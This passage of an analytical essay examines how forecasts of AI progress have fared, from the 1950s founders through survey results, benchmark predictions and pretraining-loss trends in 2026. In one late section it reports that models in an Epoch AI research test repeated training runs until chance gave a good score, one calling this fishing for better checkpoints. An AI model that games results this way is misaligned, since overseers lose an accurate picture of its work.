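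Buehler and colleagues mention large projects such as Canada's transcontinental railway and the Sydney Opera House, whose planners made their estimates in the same year as Simon's speech. Marshall and Meckling were economists at RAND, where Newell also worked in the 1950s. Their *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962) compared early estimates of when ten American weapon systems would be ready with the actual dates.

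| Project | Predicted time | Actual time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, from 1871 | 10 years | 14 years | 1.4 |
| Ten weapon systems | Varied | 2 years longer on average | 1.5 on average, 2.5 at most |
| Student theses | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 |
| Sydney Opera House, from 1957 | About 6 years | About 16 years | About 2.7 |
| Kahneman's textbook | 2 years | 8 years | 4 |
| Computer chess champion, from 1957 | 10 years | 39.5 years | 4 |
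| Machines able to do any work, from 1960 | 20 years | At least 66 years | At least 3.3 |

If Simon and Newell had corrected their chess forecast by the students' ratio, they would have predicted 1974, when the strongest programs were still far below master level. That would have removed less than a quarter of the error. The same correction would have moved Simon's 1960 forecast from 1980 to about 1993. So ordinary planning bias, of the size Buehler and colleagues measured, explains only a small part of either mistake.

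This comparison is somewhat unfair, however, because it sets one famous failure against an average, and because the students were close to finishing a familiar kind of work. Marshall and Meckling found that estimates were less accurate for more ambitious projects. After adjusting for inflation and the number produced, the latest estimate of production cost averaged about 1.3 or 1.4 times the earliest for equipment that needed only a small technical advance, and between 3.4 and 5 times for equipment that needed a large one. They did not publish the same breakdown for time estimates, but said that these were also better for less ambitious projects.

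A ratio of 4 might therefore be unremarkable for a project as ambitious as computer chess. But the costs are an imperfect guide, because weapons contractors had a strong incentive to bid low and faced little penalty for being wrong. Marshall and Meckling also excluded basic research, studying only projects that turned tested ideas into usable equipment. Most of what human-level AI required had not reached that stage in 1960.

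### Forecasting without a list of steps

A student knows roughly what a thesis involves, so even if every chapter takes longer than planned, there is a limit to how wrong the total is likely to be. Suppose somebody in 1960 had divided human-level AI into four steps of five years each. If each step took 1.6 times as long as planned, the job would take 32 years instead of 20. If the plan had also left out a step that took 40 years, such as finding a way for machines to learn everyday knowledge, the job would take 72. The planning fallacy can account for 12 of those 52 years of delay, and the rest came from not knowing that the missing step was needed.

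Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish "grind", which is work that effort and money will reliably complete, from "insight", which requires new ideas. Their example of grind is the growth of computing power. Many engineers contribute to it, and their individual successes and failures average out into a fairly steady trend. For insight, they chose the Riemann hypothesis and asked how anyone could predict when mathematicians would prove it. By 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues wrote, failed attempts since 1859 gave hardly any indication of how much longer a proof would take.

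They also claim, citing Buehler and colleagues, that managers are often quite good at estimating how long a project will take if they are not directly involved. That study gives the claim little support, since its outside observers were no more accurate than the people doing the work.

The founders were experts, but expertise helps more with some tasks than with others. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that research on experts had paid too little attention to the task, and listed task features that help or hinder good judgment. The table compares weather forecasting and AI on some of these features.

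| Experts do better when | Tomorrow's temperature | Human-level AI, seen from 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | Every day | It happens once |
| They get feedback | The next day | After decades |
| They can divide the problem into parts | Yes | Only partly, since some parts were unknown |
| They have tools to help them decide | Records and physical models | Almost none |
| Others expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

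Armstrong and colleagues consider the last of these the only clearly favourable condition for predicting when AI will arrive. Feedback is probably the most important condition. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that people gain expertise from experience only if it gives them immediate and accurate feedback, which also requires the task to be predictable. A weather forecaster can check about 3,650 daily forecasts in ten years, whereas Simon had to wait that long to check one set of four. He made his forecast for 1980 before the ten years were up.

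Lack of feedback also makes people too sure of their estimates. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, when people gave ranges that they were 98% certain contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters, who get regular feedback, were an exception. In 1970 Good gave a range of only twenty years, from 1984 to 2004, for the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine. Licklider and McCarthy, who allowed for up to 500 years, were much less likely to be wrong, though their ranges were too wide to help anyone plan.

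The planning fallacy also does not explain well who was optimistic. It concerns people's own projects, so people who build AI should predict earlier dates than people who only watch. But Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence that experts and non-experts differed in the published predictions they analysed. This is a weak test, because many of the non-experts who volunteered a date were enthusiasts. Shannon is a clearer counterexample, since he had worked on computer chess before Simon did, yet was more cautious.

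### Hindsight and the outside view in 1960

Hindsight can make the forecasts look more foolish than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told the outcome rated it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew, an effect called hindsight bias. Someone who knows that computer chess took forty years will similarly find it hard to imagine how reasonable a forecast of ten years sounded in 1957. Armstrong and colleagues add that people misremember their own predictions as having been right, so a later claim to have seen through the optimism needs some evidence from the time.

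Hindsight bias weakens the claim that any sensible person would have avoided the forecasters' mistake by taking the outside view. The forecasts were still inaccurate, and some people objected to them early, including Richard Bellman, who complained to Simon and Newell within months of the speech.

An outside view requires similar cases, but it is unclear which ones the founders should have used. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that some forecasts have almost no relevant precedents, citing the date of a cure for leukaemia. The precedents that came to mind most easily in 1957 were encouraging. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938 and exploded a bomb in 1945. Electronic computers had gone from a single room-sized machine to a commercial product in a few years, and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite six weeks before Simon spoke. In the speech, which Conversable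 Economist quotes, he doubted that he could shock anyone "in an age of nuclear fission and prospective interplanetary travel".

Kahneman and Tversky's method for correcting a forecast depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster treats as similar. He starts with the average for those cases, then moves toward his own estimate by a fraction that reflects how well such estimates usually predict the result. For example, if a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the fraction is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800.

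Suppose Simon had applied this correction to his twenty-year forecast in 1960, with a fraction of 0.2 because such forecasts are unreliable. If he had compared AI with problems that took sixty years on average, he would have got 60 − 0.2 × 40, or 52 years. If he had compared it with projects like the atomic bomb, and taken their average as ten years, he would have got 10 + 0.2 × 10, or 12 years, which is even more optimistic than his original forecast.

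Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth organisers reasoned from precedent without saying so, because AI looked like the problems they were used to solving. But Simon and Newell explicitly based their ten-year forecast on what programs had done and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", which is an inside view. They seem to have mentioned fission and space travel mainly to make their predictions sound less strange.

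By the mid-1960s, a forecaster could have used AI's own short history instead. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus took this kind of outside view in 1965, when he argued that unexpected difficulties usually followed early success in AI. He had only about ten years of evidence, and they consider him an intelligent outsider with no particular expertise in AI. But Good in 1965 and Minsky in 1967 had access to much the same history, including the missed deadlines in machine translation, so they had better grounds for caution than Simon could have had in 1957.

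## How forecasts of AI have fared since 2012

After a neural network won an image-recognition contest in 2012, money and attention returned to AI, and forecasts multiplied. Many were precise and had short deadlines, so people have already been able to check them. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics and reasoning, and been too optimistic about how soon it would drive cars or replace workers.

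### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about 2025 in which the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI did, so the forecast scored (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. The same forecasters gave a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity rating, which also happened, so that forecast scored 0.16.

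A score on one question means little, because events given a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. With many questions, a scorer can check whether they do. If forecasters give the year by which they think each event has a 50% chance of happening, about half the events should happen by the year given for them.

Timelines for human-level AI are much harder to score because each concerns one event, which may be decades away and which people define differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

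### Mathematics and reasoning

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on several tests by June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, but it solved 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected a score of 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

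A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to outcomes that later occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
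| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four misses are bad, but they are not independent, because all four results depended on language models. Anyone who underestimated those models would probably get every question wrong in the same direction.

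The institute later set up a monthly panel of experts and superforecasters. Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that the panel's experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or significantly helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with the most optimistic quarter giving 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

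The median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal and the AI must produce it without human help, so two forecasters could give dates years apart even if they agreed about the mathematics.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. The writer Scott Alexander scored the answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that six of the dates by which the researchers had given a milestone a 50% chance were too early and six were too late, as expected of unbiased forecasts.

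The researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones sooner than they expected and none later. The comparison is a little unfair, because all their predicted dates were 2024 or later, so none could yet have proved too early. AI had also reached some of the milestones before the survey, including winning at poker, so part of their error was about what AI could already do. But ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

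Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounded reasonable. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same number of years.

The next survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that forecasts had shifted greatly in just over a year.

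| Milestone | 50% date in 2022 | 50% date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2164 | 2116 |

Nobody can check the accuracy of these dates yet. The change suggests that the researchers thought they had been too cautious, since the first date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. They clearly had no settled view, because their 2023 answers for two nearly identical milestones were 69 years apart. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. For the first milestone, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability expected to wait 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a given year expected to wait 34.

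### The forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, a group called AI Digest began asking people to make forecasts for 2025, and 421 took part. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the respondents were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When the survey opened | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
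|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
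| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents predicted AI scores on the tests well, except that they underestimated scores on Cybench and, to a lesser extent, OSWorld. Some had an advantage on FrontierMath and SWE-bench because OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model while the survey was open.

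The revenue forecast was the worst underestimate. The starting figure was out of date, but that does not explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling Epoch AI's estimate of about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 would have given only about $19.2 billion.

A later forecast was also too cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

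### Robotaxis, radiologists and agents

Several prominent forecasts failed in the opposite direction.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: a car with no steering wheel or pedals will carry paying passengers | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | It had none |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or possibly 2026 | American hospitals offered a record number of training places in 2025 |
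| Musk, 2024: AI will be more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | False on any ordinary definition |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Driverless taxis did exist by 2020, when Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a service to the public near Phoenix. The forecasters were mainly wrong about how quickly they would spread. One reason for the slower spread is that the cars still need human help in unusual situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent staff requests to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than staff could answer, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) adds in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 to close doors passengers leave open.

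Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly about radiologists and had meant only the analysis of images. Image analysis is a large part of their job, but they also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so even a program that reads scans better than they do would not replace them straight away.

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports Musk's 2024 forecast. He did not define "more intelligent", but the best models of late 2025 could not do most jobs without help.

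*AI 2027* is more useful to score because it makes many specific predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. AI had accelerated research less than predicted, but OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion. By the summer of 2026, the group estimated that overall progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. It also acknowledged that the scenario had apparently been wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

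### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to score them every year until 2050. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Many readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

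In August 2026 he scored several predictions early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*:

- He had predicted driverless taxis in 50 large American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo served five in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026.
- He had predicted a robot that could help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028. He knew of no reliable demonstration of even one.
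- He had predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

These successes are less impressive than they look. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so somebody who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would have a perfect score for decades. Brooks also decides whether an event counts against his predictions. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. Waymo already appears to offer this, but Brooks objects that its cars depend on remote staff. If he counted Waymo's service, his prediction would have been too pessimistic by several years.

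Gary Marcus, who doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI, also scores his own predictions. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Like Brooks, he chose the questions himself, so neither man's record shows how well he would do on questions chosen by someone else.

### Timelines in 2026

Forecasts of human-level AI now range from the next year or so to the next century. Much of the difference comes from what people mean by the term.

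| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027*, in spring 2026 | An AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Mid-2028 |
| AI Digest's respondents, around the start of 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2030 |
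| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2047 |
| Experts on the same panel | The same | 2050 |

The experts' overall forecasts are later than the last two dates suggest. The institute first asked for the probability that most of its panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed, and the median expert said 80%. The date of 2050 assumes that this happens. With an 80% chance of agreement, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Interpolating between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 gives a date of about 2057.

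Kokotajlo's date concerns only programming, and he and his *AI 2027* coauthors now assume that governments do nothing to slow AI. They lengthened their timelines during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's summer update made its dates slightly earlier again. Other forecasters did much the same. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the people it followed moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

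### Whether the error has a direction

The scored forecasts since 2012 do not consistently err toward optimism. It is harder to tell how much the direction of the error depends on the task, because different people forecast different tasks. The claims about robotaxis came from companies with a commercial interest in robotaxis, while the mathematics forecasts came mostly from participants in forecasting tournaments, who had no such interest. The best evidence therefore comes from the same people answering several kinds of question.

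*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 such questions. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. The forecasts beat chance only narrowly. Prieto doubts that some of the computing questions had much to do with AI, since they were about supercomputers that mostly run simulations.

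Participants in the 2022 tournament likewise underestimated how well AI would do on tests but were too hopeful about physical technology. The median superforecaster predicted that 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. This suggests that people tend to underestimate progress in software and overestimate progress in machines that somebody has to build, install and maintain.

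Forecasts of adoption were too optimistic about replacing radiologists but much too cautious about AI companies' revenue. Forecasters also underestimated investment. *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner was widely thought extreme in 2024, when he forecast $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, but that the total was heading for $650 billion to $700 billion. A company can buy chips or a subscription without reorganising its work, whereas a hospital that replaces its radiologists has to change how it makes diagnoses and who is liable for mistakes.

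The errors in predicted test scores were large in the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 but much smaller in those for 2025, perhaps because forecasters had learned to expect rapid progress.

Short-range accuracy is not a guide to whose timeline to trust. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between how accurate people had been so far and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100.

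## Whether the same causes act on short timelines today

People who expect human-level AI within a few years are often told that Simon and Minsky expected it too. Mitchell made the best-known version of this comparison in 2021, arguing that four old fallacies still made AI researchers overconfident. The table gives one of her examples of each fallacy.

| Fallacy | Example in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
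|---|---|---|
| Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence | People called the language model GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence" | Its successors write software, translate and prove theorems |
| What people find easy is easy for machines, and what they find hard is hard | Holding a conversation had turned out to be among the hardest things for machines | Language models converse fluently |
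| Programs do what the words for them suggest, such as "reading" | Programs beat people on tests of "reading comprehension" but could not read nearly as well in general | Models answer questions about long documents well |
| Intelligence is all in the brain | Researchers expected human-level AI from faster hardware, with no body | Models without bodies do a great deal of office work, but robots are far behind |

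Much of this evidence is out of date. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Mitchell also called it a mistake to think that machine learning could extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. Language models have since learned a lot of common sense from text. Her physical examples hold up better, since driverless cars still need human help and nobody has built a robot that is good at charades.

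Her reasoning is harder to dismiss than her examples. Companies and reporters had praised Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and GPT-3 in much the same words, but only GPT-3 led directly to programs with broad abilities. The announcements did not help anyone predict this difference. A better clue was that GPT-3 could already do several tasks nobody had built it for, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

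### Tests and open-ended work

The blocks world was easy because Winograd had specified everything relevant in advance. Nobody does that for a language model, so the closest modern equivalent of a toy domain is probably a task whose answer is quick to check. Companies can train models on huge numbers of such tasks, and evaluators can easily score the answers.

Progress on these tasks has been rapid. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, the best models scored under 1% in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% by November.

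Scores on such tests depend partly on the software around the model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when testers let it keep its private reasoning, which the official setup had deleted after every move. Better setups may therefore explain some of the rise in scores since March. This objection does not apply to the mathematical results, because whether a proof is correct does not depend on how the model found it.

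Models have done much worse at open-ended research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

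Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models still could not match the human method, though they had probably seen it in their training data. But Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

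In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, so even specialists underestimated them. The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. One agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours on the basis of small experiments, and never changed direction in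 the remaining 100-plus hours. It concluded that no method of the kind it sought could work. The author who graded it called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Early AI researchers also generalized from too few cases, concluding from a few successes that a method would work everywhere.

The agents also had trouble deciding what was relevant, the difficulty Fodor had raised about robots. Automated reviewers pointed out most of the faults that the human graders considered fatal, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents treated all the faults as about equally important and mostly responded by adding caveats.

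These two studies are small. Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions, and their graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They also report that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its poor result in Epoch AI's test. Still, a rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, and in Prime Intellect's experiments on speeding up the training of a small model, no run produced a fundamentally new method.

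Ordinary office work falls somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI failed every task that an Epoch AI researcher took from his own job.

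People can still mistake success in an easy kind of domain for general progress, but the mistake is now smaller. SHRDLU could not do anything outside its simulated world of blocks, while the models that solve mathematical problems can also do most of the engineering in a research project and about two-thirds of what Epoch AI asked of them. A forecaster who extrapolates from mathematics to research assumes that models will also develop good judgment, and neither study gives much reason to expect that soon or to rule it out.

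### What a measured trend can support

Forecasters can now extrapolate from many measurements that the founders lacked. One of the most discussed is the record that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argued that the best way to follow progress is to measure how well a model predicts unseen text.

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The tester repeats this for every word or part of a word in a long text and averages the results. A lower average is better. The table converts OpenAI's figures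 back into a typical probability for the correct word.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Models that OpenAI expects to have further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the record for METR, which covers 13 models tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

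This is much better evidence than the founders had, because the models all learn in broadly the same way and the measurements cover several years on one scale. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that his company, Anthropic, can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after this stage of training. Nobody in 1960 could have made such a forecast for the next version of the General Problem Solver.

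But the forecast depends heavily on which part of the trend continues. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate (0.07 ÷ 0.022) and about five months at the new one (0.07 ÷ 0.156). There are several explanations for the change:

- AI may be speeding up AI research, in which case the fast rate could continue or increase.
- OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that the company had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then applied two years of research all at once. A catch-up of this kind would not last.
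- Part of it may be an error of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord, and notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz himself doubts that this explains it.

The record is also plotted against time, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against the amount of computation. A plot against time doesn't show whether a company lowered a model's loss by spending more on computation or by finding better methods. If most of the improvement came from spending, progress will slow when spending slows.

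A similar dispute surrounds broader measures of ability. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, probably because of large-scale reasoning training in both cases. On this view, each company sped up once, so it would be a mistake to see two accelerations in a row and expect a third.

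Even a perfectly reliable trend in loss would leave out a great deal, because loss does not measure reinforcement learning. In this stage, which comes after a model learns to predict text, the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two models with roughly the same loss and finds that GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability, while o3 scored 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that when loss is held fixed, publicly downloadable reasoning models still improve about half as fast as the best ones do.

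Prediction loss can also depart from its trend when measured ability does not. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models departed from its earlier trend, but two indexes of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on the possible cause. METR offers only a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use long answers.

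Most importantly, nobody knows what loss corresponds to human-level AI. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Samuel was in a similar position in 1964, when he correctly forecast the speed of computers but was wrong about what they would do. Today's forecasters still have to guess which abilities a given loss will bring, though they have less to guess than Samuel did because loss is much more closely related to ability than speed is.

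Hardware is no longer an obvious obstacle. Mitchell quotes a 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the brain, given the right software. That is ten times Moravec's figure, and a large data centre is many thousands of times faster. More computing would probably not have helped the research agents succeed either, since both agents running Opus 4.8 left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

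### Judging difficulty by human standards

Programmers no longer build AI from what specialists say about their thinking, so introspection cannot mislead them the way it misled Newell and Simon. A language model can learn to recognise a suspicious sentence or a weak chess position without anybody explaining how. But forecasters still use their own experience to judge what is difficult. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2016 that anything a typical person can do with less than a second of thought could probably be automated now or soon. Recognising a face takes less than a second, but so does noticing that a friend is upset or a glass is about to fall.

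METR measures progress by the length of software task that a model can complete. This measure also relies on a human standard, since a task's length is the time an expert needs to complete it. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's inventors, gives a length of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but it has doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models.

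These figures make an early date easy to calculate. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly five doublings from 4 hours and 50 minutes. Those doublings would take about eighteen months at the faster rate and three years at the slower one. This extrapolation is reasonable for software tasks like METR's but much riskier for other work, because the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a computer. For example, people take longer to add up a thousand numbers than to decide whether a research question is worth asking, but computers have been better than people at addition since the 1940s.

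The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The fourth may differ because companies had not concentrated on training models for those conditions.

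People also judge difficulty by human standards when they assume that abilities that go together in a person will go together in a model. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a model can produce groundbreaking mathematics without being able to write a passable conference paper in the same field, though a person who could do the first could presumably do the second. Judging models this way could make forecasts too early, if the missing ability takes decades to develop. It can also make them too late, as when specialists expected agents to fail at engineering that the agents could do.

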